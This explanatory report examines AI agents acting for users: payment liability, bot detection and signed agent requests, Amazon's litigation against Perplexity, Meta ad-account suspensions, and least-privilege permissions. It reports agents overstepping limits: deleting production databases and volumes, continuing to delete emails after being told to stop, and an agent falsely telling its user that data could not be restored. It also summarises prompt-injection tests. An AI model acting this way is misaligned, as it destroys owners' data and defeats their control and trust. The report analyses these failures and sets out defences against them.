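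For businesses, it was too narrow even in June. When Claude Code set up a $375-a-month Azure database for a developer, it in effect made a purchase without going through a checkout. Cloud and advertising accounts bill a stored card for whatever their users create, so the charge reaches the card's fraud controls as a routine monthly payment to a familiar company. Mastercard is moving further in this direction with a feature that, according to Global News, lets a coffee shop authorize an agent to buy services from advertising providers for a campaign.

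### Who bears the loss

The customer or the shop usually pays for an agent's mistake. In the United States, which of them pays depends partly on the type of card.

Regulation E covers debit cards and other electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts. It limits a customer's liability for an unauthorized transfer to $50 if they report it within two business days, and generally to $500 if they report it later. But under the official commentary, a customer who gives a card to a relative or colleague is fully liable if that person exceeds the agreed limits, until the customer tells the bank that the person is no longer authorized. Goodwin applies the same reasoning to AI agents and considers the question largely settled. Chargeflow considers it open because it found no guidance applying the rule to software from the regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). A customer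 who reported a mistaken $900 purchase the next day would lose $900 under Goodwin's reading, but at most $50 if the CFPB treated the payment as unauthorized. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, also reads the rule as leaving customers without dispute rights in such cases and wants the CFPB to change it.

Regulation Z, which covers credit cards, treats a payment as authorized if the person who made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. An agent that exceeds its instructions arguably still has apparent authority. However, the customer can separately dispute goods that they didn't accept or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed. Goodwin notes that the seller bears the loss in practice if that dispute succeeds, and that customers who dislike what the agent chose have a reason to claim it wasn't delivered as agreed.

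Shops that lose many disputes can also get into trouble with the card networks. Visa's standard rule classes a merchant as "excessive" if its fraud reports and disputes total at least 1,500 a month and equal at least 1.5% of its payments. Suppose a shop takes 100,000 online payments a month, 10,000 of them from agents. If 1% of ordinary payments and 6% of agents' payments lead to a dispute or fraud report, the shop has 900 + 600 = 1,500 in total and meets both conditions.

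Visa issued its first rules for agent payments in April 2026. According to Chargeflow, the edition of 24 October makes the cardholder responsible for any actions by an "Agentic Payment Provider", the company whose agent makes the purchase. The provider must obtain the cardholder's consent, buy only according to the cardholder's criteria and keep order confirmations available for at least 120 days. Visa can disqualify a provider. It created no new dispute procedure for mistaken orders, but cardholders keep their existing dispute rights. American Express, by contrast, has promised to back its card members when a registered agent buys for them, although Suresh points out that this doesn't settle what losses the shop has to absorb.

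A customer can also bring a claim against the agent's provider. Goodwin expects customers to argue that the provider broke its contract or exceeded its authority, and courts would have to decide each case from what the customer said and what the records show. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) identifies a stronger right in the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 states have adopted. On its reading, customers can reverse a transaction if the agent gave them no way to prevent or correct the error, and a provider can't remove this right by contract. A final review screen like the Wallet's therefore protects the provider as well as the customer, since someone who approved the exact items and total will find it hard to argue later that the agent acted alone.

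Officials disagree about whether this is fair. At a banking conference in November, a New York enforcement attorney said AI providers should bear the losses when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said in September that it was not the time for new laws on agents, but warned companies not to use agents to escape blame. On 11 November, the European Commission proposed a law that would require providers to let consumers choose whether an agent confirms all, some or none of their purchases. Consumers would keep their usual rights whichever they chose. Britain's Treasury has consulted on its own payment rules but had not published a response by mid-November.

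Businesses have less protection than consumers. State law governs their bank payments and all wire transfers, and lets a bank and its customer agree on a security procedure. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the payment generally binds the customer even if nobody authorized it. A company whose agent wires $40,000 to the wrong supplier would therefore usually have to recover the money from the supplier rather than the bank.

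## Bot detection and account suspension

A shop's website has usually estimated whether a visitor is a person or a program before the shop's fraud controls score a payment. Sites block programs because criminals use them to try stolen passwords and resellers use them to buy up scarce goods. A program logging in to a customer's account used to be good evidence that somebody had stolen the password, but now the program may be an agent acting for the customer.

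### How sites recognize software

A site can start by checking the visitor's IP address. Security companies sell lists of addresses that have sent spam or attacks, and of addresses that belong to data centres, which few people browse from. Bot operators respond by renting "residential proxies", which pass their traffic through home internet connections.

Websites also check the browser for signs of automation. A browser sends a user-agent string giving its name and version, but any program can send the string of an ordinary browser. Scripts on the page therefore also collect a fingerprint, which combines details such as screen size, fonts and graphics hardware. Supermetrics, which sells connections to advertising data, lists traces that automation tools leave, including JavaScript variables and extra elements in the page. Browsers set one such variable, navigator.webdriver, to true when a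 program is controlling them. Raman writes in *AWS Just Backed Signed Bot Traffic. Here's How HTTP Message Signatures Work* that part of the industry falsifies this variable and uses residential proxies to make agents look human.

Timing also helps sites detect bots. A person pauses unevenly, while a script may change a budget exactly every 15 minutes. If the evidence is still unclear, the site can present a challenge such as a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software. Models that can read images can easily solve many of these puzzles.

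A site may block a hosted agent because it can't see the customer's device or location, but admit an agent in Perplexity's Comet browser, which runs on the customer's own computer. Device and location don't show whether the customer sent the agent or whether it will do what they asked.

Even a detector that recognized software perfectly would now make many wrong decisions. Suppose programs log in to a shop's customer accounts 1,000 times a day, and 950 of those logins use stolen passwords. Blocking them all stops 50 legitimate logins. If customers' agents then add 2,000 legitimate logins a day while the logins with stolen passwords stay at 950, the same rule stops 2,050 legitimate logins, and about two-thirds of its blocks are wrong.

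### How Web Bot Auth identifies an agent

Agents could instead identify themselves in a way that others can't fake. Web Bot Auth is a proposed standard for this, set out by Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*. Meunier works for Cloudflare, whose network sits between many websites and their visitors, and Major for Google. The process has five steps:

1. The operator, the company that runs the agent, generates a private key and a matching public key.
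2. It publishes the public key in a directory at a standard address on its own website.
3. The agent's software signs each request with the private key and adds a header, Signature-Agent, that indicates where the directory is.
4. The site, or a network such as Cloudflare's working for it, fetches the public key and checks the signature.
5. The site decides whether to admit the agent.

The IETF, which sets many internet standards, specifies in its June draft, *HTTP Message Signatures for Bots* (2026), that the signature must include the site's name or the page's full address, its creation and expiry times, an identifier for the key, and the label "web-bot-auth". Castle's *How to authenticate OpenAI Operator requests using HTTP message signatures* shows an example from OpenAI's agent in which the signature lasts exactly an hour and contains a nonce, a random value that a site can store in order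 to reject a copied request.

Adoption has begun, mostly among large companies. OpenAI's agent signs its requests, and Cloudflare's *Web Bot Auth* describes the method as one way to get onto the company's list of verified bots and agents. Raman reports that AWS has released a preview for its hosted agent browser, built with the security companies Cloudflare, Akamai and HUMAN Security. But the protocol is still a draft, and the August version expires in February 2027 unless it is renewed or replaced.

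Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* accepts that signatures are the right long-term approach but objects to how Cloudflare uses them. The article argues that Cloudflare built its system for bots, added "signed agents" as a label, and made itself the arbiter of who gets in. Cloudflare does recognize that a company's crawler works for that company, while a hosted agent works for whichever customer gave it the task. But the signature identifies the operator, which may have millions of customers. A site that blocks the key because one agent misbehaved also blocks the operator's other agents.

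A valid signature also doesn't show that the action is right. The draft doesn't require the signature to cover the body of a request, where an API call usually specifies what to change. Even a signature that covered the body would only prove that nobody altered the request in transit. If Cursor had signed the PocketOS deletion request, Railway would have known which company's agent was deleting the volume, but the signature wouldn't have prevented the deletion.

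Signing requests also makes an agent easier to block, because a site that wants no agents can refuse every request that carries an operator's signature. This gives operators a reason not to sign. Amazon and Perplexity have been in dispute over a very similar issue since 2025.

### Whether a site may refuse a customer's agent

The agent in Perplexity's Comet browser can shop on Amazon from inside a customer's account. In a letter demanding that Perplexity stop, Amazon (2025) wrote that Perplexity had agreed to keep its agents out of the store until the two companies reached terms, then sent them in without notice. Comet's user-agent string did not show when its agent was active. According to IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*, Amazon blocked the browser by its fingerprint, and Perplexity released an update that got around the block. The companies dispute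 whether Perplexity did this knowingly.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law, and a similar California law. A district court granted an injunction against Perplexity in March 2026, but the courts suspended it during the appeal. On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit appeals court overturned the injunction. Judge Smith (2026) explained for the panel in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* that the hacking law applies to whoever "accesses" a computer, which means entering it. Comet's agent takes screenshots on the customer's computer, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions. Only the customer's browser contacts Amazon, so the panel concluded that the customer accesses Amazon, using the agent as a tool. The judges added that, on Amazon's reading of the law, customers could face criminal charges for helping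 Perplexity gain access.

The panel decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on the evidence so far. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) goes further than the ruling when it says that no statute now lets retailers bar agent traffic. The panel left open what would happen if Perplexity exercised more control over the agent, and it didn't consider other kinds of claim. The facts would also be different for an agent whose browser runs on its operator's servers, because the operator's computer would be contacting the site. The panel added that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

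Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, calling the agent "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The case then returned to the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies on contract law. In it, Amazon also accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026).

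Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's personal AI assistant, after Meta refused a request to remove Amazon from it. Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta says the details go into secure storage, where the agent can use them without seeing them. Both statements could be true, since Meta could store the passwords without letting the model read them. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents as well.

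Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says must work openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. It argues that an agent may miss the best price or delivery option and put customer data at risk. The appeals judges found the evidence for these harms weak. Only one of the security risks Amazon's expert cited involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon.

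Perplexity responds that the customer chose the agent, that login details stay on the customer's computer, and that Amazon is "more interested in serving you ads", as quoted by Insurance Journal (2025). Amazon also has its own shopping agents, which gives it a commercial reason to exclude competitors. The EFF, a digital rights group that supported Perplexity in court, argues that the customer operates the tool. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents* reports that the institute and the American Civil Liberties Union also urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the hacking laws.

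Amazon's demand that agents identify themselves seems easier to justify than a ban on all agents. A site has to be able to tell an agent from a person before it can ask the customer to confirm an agent's large order, or let the agent fill a basket but not pay. But Perplexity would have little reason to identify its agent if Amazon's only response were to block it, and neither company has offered the other a solution.

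The reliance on contract means that a site can suspend customers even if it can't stop the operator. Customers are the ones who accepted Amazon's terms, and the notice shown to Muse users says that access by an unauthorized agent violates those terms.

### Meta's disabled advertising accounts

In early 2026, advertisers began reporting that Meta had disabled their accounts after they connected AI agents. *AI-Related Ad Account Shutdowns, Meta AI Chat, and More*, a newsletter for advertisers, mentioned several cases from one week, including one in which a person claimed to have lost 17 accounts. Only some of the owners had recovered their accounts. The best-known case came from a Reddit user who had given Claude Code write access. Supermetrics says the agent pulled reports and moved budgets faster than any human manager would, and that Meta shut down the user's whole business portfolio after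 about a week.

Meta has said very little about the cause. Its notice to owners, quoted in Bello's *Meta Ads MCP ban* (2026), refers to "an automation that doesn't follow our rules" but doesn't identify the tool or the request that broke them. The available explanations therefore come from advertisers and from vendors such as Supermetrics and Porter Metrics (Bello's company), which both sell connections they present as the safe alternative.

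| Alleged trigger | Who suggests it | With Meta's official connector |
|---|---|---|
| An app that Meta has not reviewed | Bello | No longer applies |
| Changes made faster than a person could make them | Bello and Supermetrics; the newsletter guesses at the volume of API calls | Still possible |
| Immediate retries after errors | Bello, citing the Reddit thread | Still possible |
| AI-made ads without the required label | Bello | Still possible |
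| An agent clicking through Meta's website | Supermetrics, as the main cause; Bello, as a certain breach | Avoided if the agent uses only the connector |

The two vendors disagree about the main cause. Supermetrics says that nearly every reported ban involved an agent operating the website through a browser. Bello says that the Reddit user's agent went through the API, where every caller is a program, so it doesn't matter whether the agent looks human. If Bello is right, using an official API didn't protect that account.

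The retry explanation is plausible, since an agent that ignores the waiting time after a refusal produces errors quickly. Bello notes that, to qualify under Meta's rules, an app must make at least 500 calls over 15 days with an error rate below 15%. An agent that makes 100 successful calls and then repeats one refused change 20 times has an error rate of almost 17%. But there is no evidence that Meta disables accounts for missing this qualification threshold. Bello also cites limits of four changes an hour to an ad set's budget and ten changes a day to a spending limit. Meta set those limits in May 2026, so they can't explain suspensions from earlier in the year.

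On 29 April, Meta launched official AI connectors, including an MCP server for its advertising system. Owners log in with their Facebook account, so they don't have to give an agent a secret key or rely on an unreviewed app. New campaigns stay paused until a person activates them. In its help pages, again as quoted by Bello, Meta calls the server safe and says it's "unlikely that an account would be banned simply for using it". This assurance can't apply to the early cases, which predate the server. It also covers only connecting, and an agent can still make too many changes or publish ads that break Meta's rules.

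Meta is introducing the server gradually, and an account that doesn't have access yet returns a message that some owners mistake for a ban.

Bello's main advice is to give the agent read-only access, which prevents rapid changes and unlabelled ads. It is also supposed to rule out every other trigger except the unreviewed app, but an agent can still cause repeated errors by retrying failed reads as fast as failed writes. Supermetrics warns that aggressive polling through an official API can lead to an account review.

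Like the failures developers reported on GitHub, these cases don't show how often things go wrong. Some of the suspended accounts may also have broken other rules.

### When a suspension costs more than the mistake

Suspension is a poor way to contain an agent's mistakes. If Supermetrics is right that Meta's systems accumulate suspicious signals for about a week before suspending an account, the agent can keep making bad changes all that time. The suspension then stops everything at once, including campaigns the agent never touched.

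An agent that wastes $100 a day on badly chosen ads costs a shop $700 in a week. If the shop's other advertising earns $1,000 a day in profit and Meta then disables the account for ten days, the shop loses another $10,000. Bello warns that a restored account can also come back without its custom audiences (the lists of people an advertiser targets) or the history from its pixel (the code that records what visitors do on the advertiser's site).

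A suspension can also affect people whose agents did nothing wrong. According to Bello, several outside connectors sent all their customers' requests through one shared developer app, so when Meta flagged the app, the flag affected every account connected through it.

Appeals go through an automated review, and Bello describes near-identical refusals with no obvious way to reach a person. Owners who got their accounts back tended to have an agency or a Meta account manager to argue their case. Bello advises owners to stop the agent before appealing, because continued activity could trigger the same detection again.

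Wrongly suspended users with no connection to advertising agents report the same difficulty. The Next Web's *Meta's AI is deleting accounts* (2026) describes Camille Hanson, who ran an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers on Facebook and Instagram. In March, Meta accused the business of fraud and deception. A week after Hanson appealed, Meta replied, "You cannot request another review of this decision." Athenia Rodney's community group lost its accounts after hackers seized them. Rodney sent identity documents and wrote to Meta employees, but made no progress until The New York Times intervened. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person review appeals.

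Meta says its new AI moderation makes 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catches 10% more violations. It says its older tools issued the five bans the newspaper asked about. If human moderators would have wrongly banned 1,000 accounts, a 13% reduction would still leave 870 wrongful bans. Appeals matter most to the owners of those 870 accounts, and the lower error rate doesn't help them if another automated system rejects their appeals.

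Platforms have reasons to act firmly and explain little. A fraudster who learns the threshold can stay just below it, and an account spending stolen money may do a lot of damage while a moderator investigates. Those reasons are weaker for an established advertiser whose agent has started repeating a refused request. When Meta's API blocks a caller for exceeding a limit, it already returns the time until access resumes. Meta could extend that block to all changes by the agent's app, tell the owner which requests caused it, and leave existing campaigns running.

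## Permissions: what an agent's credential allows

A permission check can refuse a single request before it runs, whereas suspending an account removes all of its owner's access, usually after an agent has done harm. The check's result doesn't depend on how fast the caller works or whether it looks human. However, the check can only refuse what somebody has already decided to prohibit, and owners often give agents credentials with few restrictions.

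### How a platform decides

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) describes access control as a wall around each protected object, with a door and a guard. The guard admits a visitor who presents something that matches what the guard knows.

Suppose an agent asks a cloud host to delete a volume. The host first identifies whose credential the agent presented, then checks whether the credential's scope covers both the action (deletion) and the resource (this particular volume). Some platforms add conditions. Saltzer and Schroeder gave the examples of a file that people may open only on weekdays between nine and four, and one that they may change only if two users agree. They also described passwords that expire on a set date or after a set number of uses.

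Two of their design principles matter especially for agents. "Complete mediation" means the system checks every access to every object. "Fail-safe defaults" means the system refuses anything nobody has explicitly allowed. An owner who forgets to allow a necessary action soon finds out, because the agent's work stops. If the owner lists forbidden actions instead, an omission can go unnoticed until the agent takes the missing action. Such a list is likely to have gaps because an agent composes its requests as it goes.

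### Least privilege and the confused deputy

Saltzer and Schroeder also stated the principle of least privilege: every program and user should have only "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was to limit the damage from an accident or error.

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes what can happen when a program has more authority than its current job requires. At Tymshare, a company that sold computer time, a compiler kept statistics in a file in its own directory, so staff gave it permission to write to any file there. The same directory held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the records.

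Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it had authority from two sources, the company and the user, and no way to specify which one it was using. Hardy's solution was a capability, a reference that both identifies an object and carries permission to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the user would supply another for the debugging output. A user without access to the billing file could not supply a capability for it.

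Agents mix authorities in a similar way. PocketOS created its token to manage web domains, but the agent used it to delete a volume while trying to fix a login problem. The compiler wrote to a location that a user had specified, whereas the agent chose both the action and the target, so it could misuse the token without a user specifying the wrong target.

### The tokens that can change a domain name

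Suppose a shop asks an agent to move its website to a new domain name. Any of the tokens below would let the agent do this. The first two give the same access as Railway's account and project tokens. The others are examples of what a platform could offer, and the lifetimes are also illustrative.

| Token | Lifetime | What else the agent could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Whole account | Until revoked | Delete any database, service or domain in every workspace the owner belongs to |
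| One project | Until revoked | Delete the project's databases, including the live one |
| Domains only, whole account | Until revoked | Take any of the company's websites offline by removing its domain |
| Domains only, one website | One hour | Take that website offline |
| This one change, old and new names fixed | Ten minutes, one use | Nothing |

A short token lifetime mainly protects against misuse during later tasks. The domain change may take only a few minutes, but a token that lasts a year remains usable long afterward. If somebody leaves it in a file, an agent doing unrelated work months later can find and use it, as the PocketOS agent did. A ten-minute token would have expired by then.

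Limiting a token's scope reduces the damage an agent can do by mistake while the token is valid. The PocketOS agent's deletion took nine seconds, so it could still have happened with an account-wide token that expired after ten minutes. A token that covered only domains would have prevented the deletion even if it never expired, but the agent could still have used it to take a customer's site offline.

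Whatever issues these tokens needs broader authority than any token it issues. If the agent can request any token, it has that broader authority in practice. The shop therefore needs a person or ordinary code to decide which token each job gets, and it must store the issuer's credential where the agent can't read it.

### Why an instruction is not a permission

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from Replit, whose platform lets people build software by describing it. Fortune reported that the agent deleted data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies from a live database. The system was under a "code and action freeze," which was supposed to prevent any changes to production. The agent also told Lemkin that restoring the data wouldn't work, but he was able to restore it.

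The freeze evidently didn't remove the agent's ability to write to the database. A platform could enforce a freeze by making the agent's credential read-only in production until a designated person lifts the restriction. The model might still produce a delete command, but the database would reject it.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that it "should never be possible" for an agent in development to delete production data. He announced automatic separation of development and production databases, which limits the agent's access regardless of its instructions. The company was also working on a planning-only mode, which would give similar protection only if the software withheld the tools for making changes, rather than just instructing the model not to use them.

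An agent can also lose its instructions during a long session. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes how Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected an agent called OpenClaw to a real email account in February 2026. Yue told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to take no action without approval. The same arrangement had worked for weeks on a smaller test inbox. The agent apparently lost the instruction while compressing the larger inbox to fit the model's working memory, and started deleting messages. It continued despite messages telling it to stop, so Yue had to run to the computer to halt it. A read-only credential would have prevented the deletions, because its limits don't depend on what is in the model's memory.

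SmarterArticles also reports an October 2026 study from Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon in which agents exceeded the authority their users had given them in 19.2% of cases across thousands of test runs. The rate may differ in ordinary work, but 19.2% is high enough that an owner shouldn't rely on an instruction to protect anything irreplaceable.

### Agents that inherit their user's role

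When a person connects an agent to a platform by logging in, the simplest design lets the agent do everything that person can do. Meta's advertising connectors worked this way at first, according to *Meta AI Ad Connectors for ChatGPT and Claude Just Shipped*, an article from the marketing agency Elevarus. If an administrator who managed eight advertising accounts connected an agent, the agent could change all eight, even if its task concerned only one.

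A later article, Elevarus' *The Meta Ads MCP for Claude*, describes a subtler version of the problem. The connector listed narrow scopes, such as reading campaigns or updating a budget, but the underlying token applied to the whole account. If the token included the ads_management permission, an agent could make changes even in a session labelled read-only. Elevarus recommends a separate user for each agent, with a token limited to ads_read for agents that only report on results. Elevarus sells reviews of advertising accounts, so it has an interest in emphasizing the danger, but its advice follows the standard principle of least privilege.

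Meta has since closed part of the gap. *Meta's ads MCP server is now available for developers* (Levitan and Patel, 2026, updated in September) describes rules that set what an agent can do on a particular advertising account or product catalogue. An owner can require approval, or let the agent read performance data but not change budgets, campaigns or ads. Previously, owners had to set these rules one account at a time in Meta's business settings. Developers can now set them for many accounts through an API, including when a new client connects.

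An agent no longer has to inherit its user's whole role if the account has access to the permission rules and somebody sets them. An advertiser who connects an agent without setting any rules probably still gives it the full role. The API for managing the rules creates a new risk, because an agent whose token can reach it could loosen a rule that blocked its request. The owner should therefore manage the rules with a different credential.

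The setup instructions for developers who use their own tokens don't encourage narrow access either. Meta's *Get started*, from July 2026, lists seven permissions to grant when requesting a token, including permissions to manage ads, product catalogues and the business itself. An agent that writes a weekly performance report needs few of the seven.

Other advertising platforms initially gave agents less access. Snap currently offers agents only read access and requires an organization to approve each agent separately, even when two agents come from the same company. X lets users choose between scopes such as ads.read and ads.write. When a user connects Grok through its website, however, the scopes are already filled in, and X instructs the user to delete all but three or four. A user who skips that step may give the agent more access than it needs.

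### Standards for delegated access

Most of these connections use OAuth. The user logs in on the platform's own page, sees which permissions the program is requesting and approves them. The platform then issues a token to the program, which never receives the user's password.

TinyFish lists three authorization mechanisms in the June 2025 version of the MCP specification: audience-bound tokens, resource indicators and least-privilege scoping. An audience-bound token names the server it is for, and other servers should reject it. A resource indicator is the part of the token request that specifies that server. If an agent's calendar token also worked on its advertising server, a faulty calendar server could pass the token on and change the user's ad campaigns. Binding the token to the calendar server prevents this. TinyFish points out that these three mechanisms are central to the capability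 systems Hardy recommended, although the specification doesn't mention his work.

Audience binding wouldn't have protected PocketOS, because the agent sent Railway's token to Railway. Scoping could have, but a protocol can only carry the scopes that a platform defines. If a platform has no scope that allows domain changes but not database deletion, the agent can't request one.

Short-lived tokens can also make an agent's access seem briefer than it is. X's login process renews the tokens automatically if the agent has the offline.access scope, which X tells users to keep. Users don't have to log in repeatedly, and a leaked token soon stops working, but the agent keeps its access until somebody revokes it, even if its task ended long ago.

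The signed payment mandates described earlier come closer to permission for a single task, since they can specify what an agent may buy, at what price and until when. A cloud host would need a similar mandate for server changes, with the identifier of the volume instead of the product.

### Narrowing access automatically

Writing a separate permission for every task takes time, and owners who find it tedious will go back to broad tokens. Two research projects from 2026 try to automate this work.

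Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, propose hiding dangerous tools from a model until its task requires them. Their method, Risk-Aware Causal Gating, needs a written contract for each tool that lists what the tool requires, what it produces, how risky it is and which approvals it needs. For example, the tool for sending an email needs a confirmed recipient. Before each step, the software does the following:

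1. It finds the lowest-cost series of tools that leads from the current state to the goal.
2. It selects the tools on that path that could run next.
3. It hides any risky tool whose approval is missing.
4. If no tools remain, it offers the safest one that can obtain a missing approval. If there isn't one, it stops and asks for outside help.

The cost of a path adds the ordinary cost c of each tool to a penalty for its risk:

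cost = Σ c + λ Σ risk

The risk value is 0 for a low-risk tool, 1 for medium and 4 for high. The owner chooses λ, which sets how strongly the method avoids risk. If every tool has an ordinary penalty of 1, a single high-risk deletion has a penalty of 1 + 4λ, while three low-risk steps that reach the same goal have a total penalty of 3. The method therefore selects the low-risk route when λ is above 0.5.

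Iyer and Babu tested this on 100 simulated tools for email, calendars and files. Of the 182 tasks, 80 offered a tempting high-risk tool before the agent had approval to use it. In the main test, they used a simple program instead of a language model, to separate the effect of hiding tools from the quality of the model's decisions. The last column shows the number of tokens, the units in which language models process text.

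| What the agent could see | Risky tools visible per step | Unapproved exposures per task | Tasks completed | Tool text per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 tools | 26.00 | 76.16 | 100% | 29,875 |
| The ten closest keyword matches | 2.66 | 5.51 | 100% | 3,414 |
| Tools that could run at that point | 1.51 | 3.11 | 100% | 2,464 |
| Next tools on the path, ignoring risk | 0.20 | 0.11 | 100% | 1,252 |
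| Risk-Aware Causal Gating, λ = 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 89% | 1,241 |
| Risk-Aware Causal Gating, λ = 2 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 100% | 1,350 |

With λ at 2, the average number of risky tools visible at each step fell from 26 to 0.18, without reducing the number of completed tasks. Most of that reduction came from showing only the next tools on the path, a method the same researchers had developed earlier. The new gate removed the few unapproved exposures that remained. When λ was set too low, at 0.5, the method chose risky shortcuts and then blocked them for lack of approval, so 11% of the tasks failed.

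The researchers also tested seven language models by planting malicious instructions in the emails and files the models read. Under the earlier method, each model called the targeted tool in 25% of trials. With the gate, none did, and all seven completed every task that legitimately required a risky tool. The models processed about 17% more text per task, partly because they sometimes needed an extra step to obtain approval.

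The zeros are unsurprising, because a model can't call a tool that the software has withheld. The 25% also reflects the test's design, since Iyer and Babu put a dangerous shortcut in 20 of the 80 stress tasks. Hiding the tools didn't prevent legitimate work, which is a more useful finding, but the tools were simulated and each task's goal was already written in a form the software could use. In practice, something has to translate the owner's request into that form, and a mistake there could make the wrong tools available.

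The contracts are another weak point. In the test, reading a file is enough to set the approval for deleting it, though few owners would consider that approval. Iyer and Babu also state that their method doesn't catch wrong inputs to an approved tool, so an agent with permission to delete a test volume could still give the production volume's identifier. The method also fails if the agent has another way to act. For example, a coding agent with a terminal could send the hidden request with curl.

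*Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu et al., 2026) describes a system that restricts what a tool can do once an agent has called it. The system is meant for tools whose descriptions are wrong or incomplete. In one example, a tool described as only writing a file also sends the file's size to an outside server. The system analyses the tool's code to find every way it can write files or use the network. The tool's developer then wraps those operations in small sandboxes, and a second analysis checks that no sandbox is missing. For each call, the agent's software sends the sandboxes a policy, which might allow writes only in the current project folder and block network access if the code is confidential.

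The study replayed recorded agent sessions in three scenarios, each with an intended version and a harmful one. In the first scenario's harmful version, the agent guessed the wrong folder for a file. In the second's, a tool secretly reported on its use. In the third's, the agent copied a settings file containing a secret key into a project and then published the project.

| Protection | Intended versions allowed | Harmful versions blocked |
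|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| One sandbox with a fixed policy | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Code analysis alone | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Code analysis and a sandbox for each operation | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Six cases can show that the design is workable, but they are too few to estimate rates of exposure or task completion. Adam and colleagues also assumed that a correct policy was available for every request, which leaves the hardest part of least privilege unsolved. They suggest that a language model could write the policies, but it could write a bad one if it misinterpreted the task.

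The system is least suited to agents that act on platforms. It controls web access by domain, so it can allow or block an agent's access to a cloud host, but it can't tell a request to list volumes from a request to delete one. Adam and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest that the servers could help enforce the policy. For a platform, that would mean offering narrower scopes.

### The dispute over Amazon's Kiro

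One objection to calling these incidents AI failures is that they are ordinary access-control mistakes. Amazon made that argument in February 2026, after the Financial Times linked its coding agent, Kiro, to an AWS outage the previous December. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, four people told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro change a system that customers use. The agent decided to delete and recreate the environment, and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

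Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the event affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking cloud spending, in one region. It also said a misconfigured role could cause the same problem with any developer tool or a manual change. It called the newspaper's report of a second AWS outage "entirely false". According to The Decoder, Amazon also said that by default Kiro asks for authorization before acting, and that the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence.

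The two accounts are compatible on the main point. Amazon said the engineer had broader permissions than expected. The Financial Times reported that AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of the engineers who used them, gave the tools the same permissions, and didn't require the usual approval from a second person. In its published reply, Amazon didn't deny that Kiro chose the deletion. The company later made peer review mandatory for access to production, which is the kind of two-person requirement Saltzer and Schroeder described.

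Amazon is right about the remedy, since a narrower role would have prevented the outage whether a person or an agent was using it. Its claim of coincidence is less convincing. Engineers often have permission to do things their colleagues trust them not to do, such as deleting a working environment to fix a small fault. An agent that inherits an engineer's role doesn't necessarily have the judgement that made the role acceptable. Hardy noticed something similar about the compiler, whose code was correct when written and became wrong only when staff gave the compiler the extra permission.

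Neither side has published the figures needed to tell whether agents misuse broad roles more often than engineers do. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. In March, the company's retail website had several serious outages in one week, and internal documents mentioned a "trend of incidents" tied to "Gen-AI assisted changes", according to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools directly and that faulty AI-written code wasn't the root cause. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported that the company still held a mandatory meeting about the outages. Comparing agents with engineers would require the number of changes each made, as well as the number of incidents.

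### Where narrow permissions fall short

Many platforms don't offer scopes narrow enough for a single task. Meta's server for managing developers' apps has two permission levels, Read and Manage. An agent that needs to correct one notification address must have Manage, which also allows the server's other changes to that app. Meta warns that an agent can directly call anything its scopes allow, and advises developers to keep separate apps for development and production. An owner can often make up for a coarse scope by dividing resources this way, but then has more accounts to maintain.

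Owners also can't foresee everything a task will require. An agent investigating a failed payment may find that the fault is in another service, which its token doesn't cover. If an agent does 200 tasks a day and 5% of them need extra access, its owner will get ten requests a day, and an overnight job may have to wait until morning. Owners may be tempted to add each new permission to the agent's standing token. After a few months, the token may cover nearly everything, because nobody has a reason to remove a permission that causes no trouble. Granting the extra access only until the task ends avoids this, but somebody still has to grant it.

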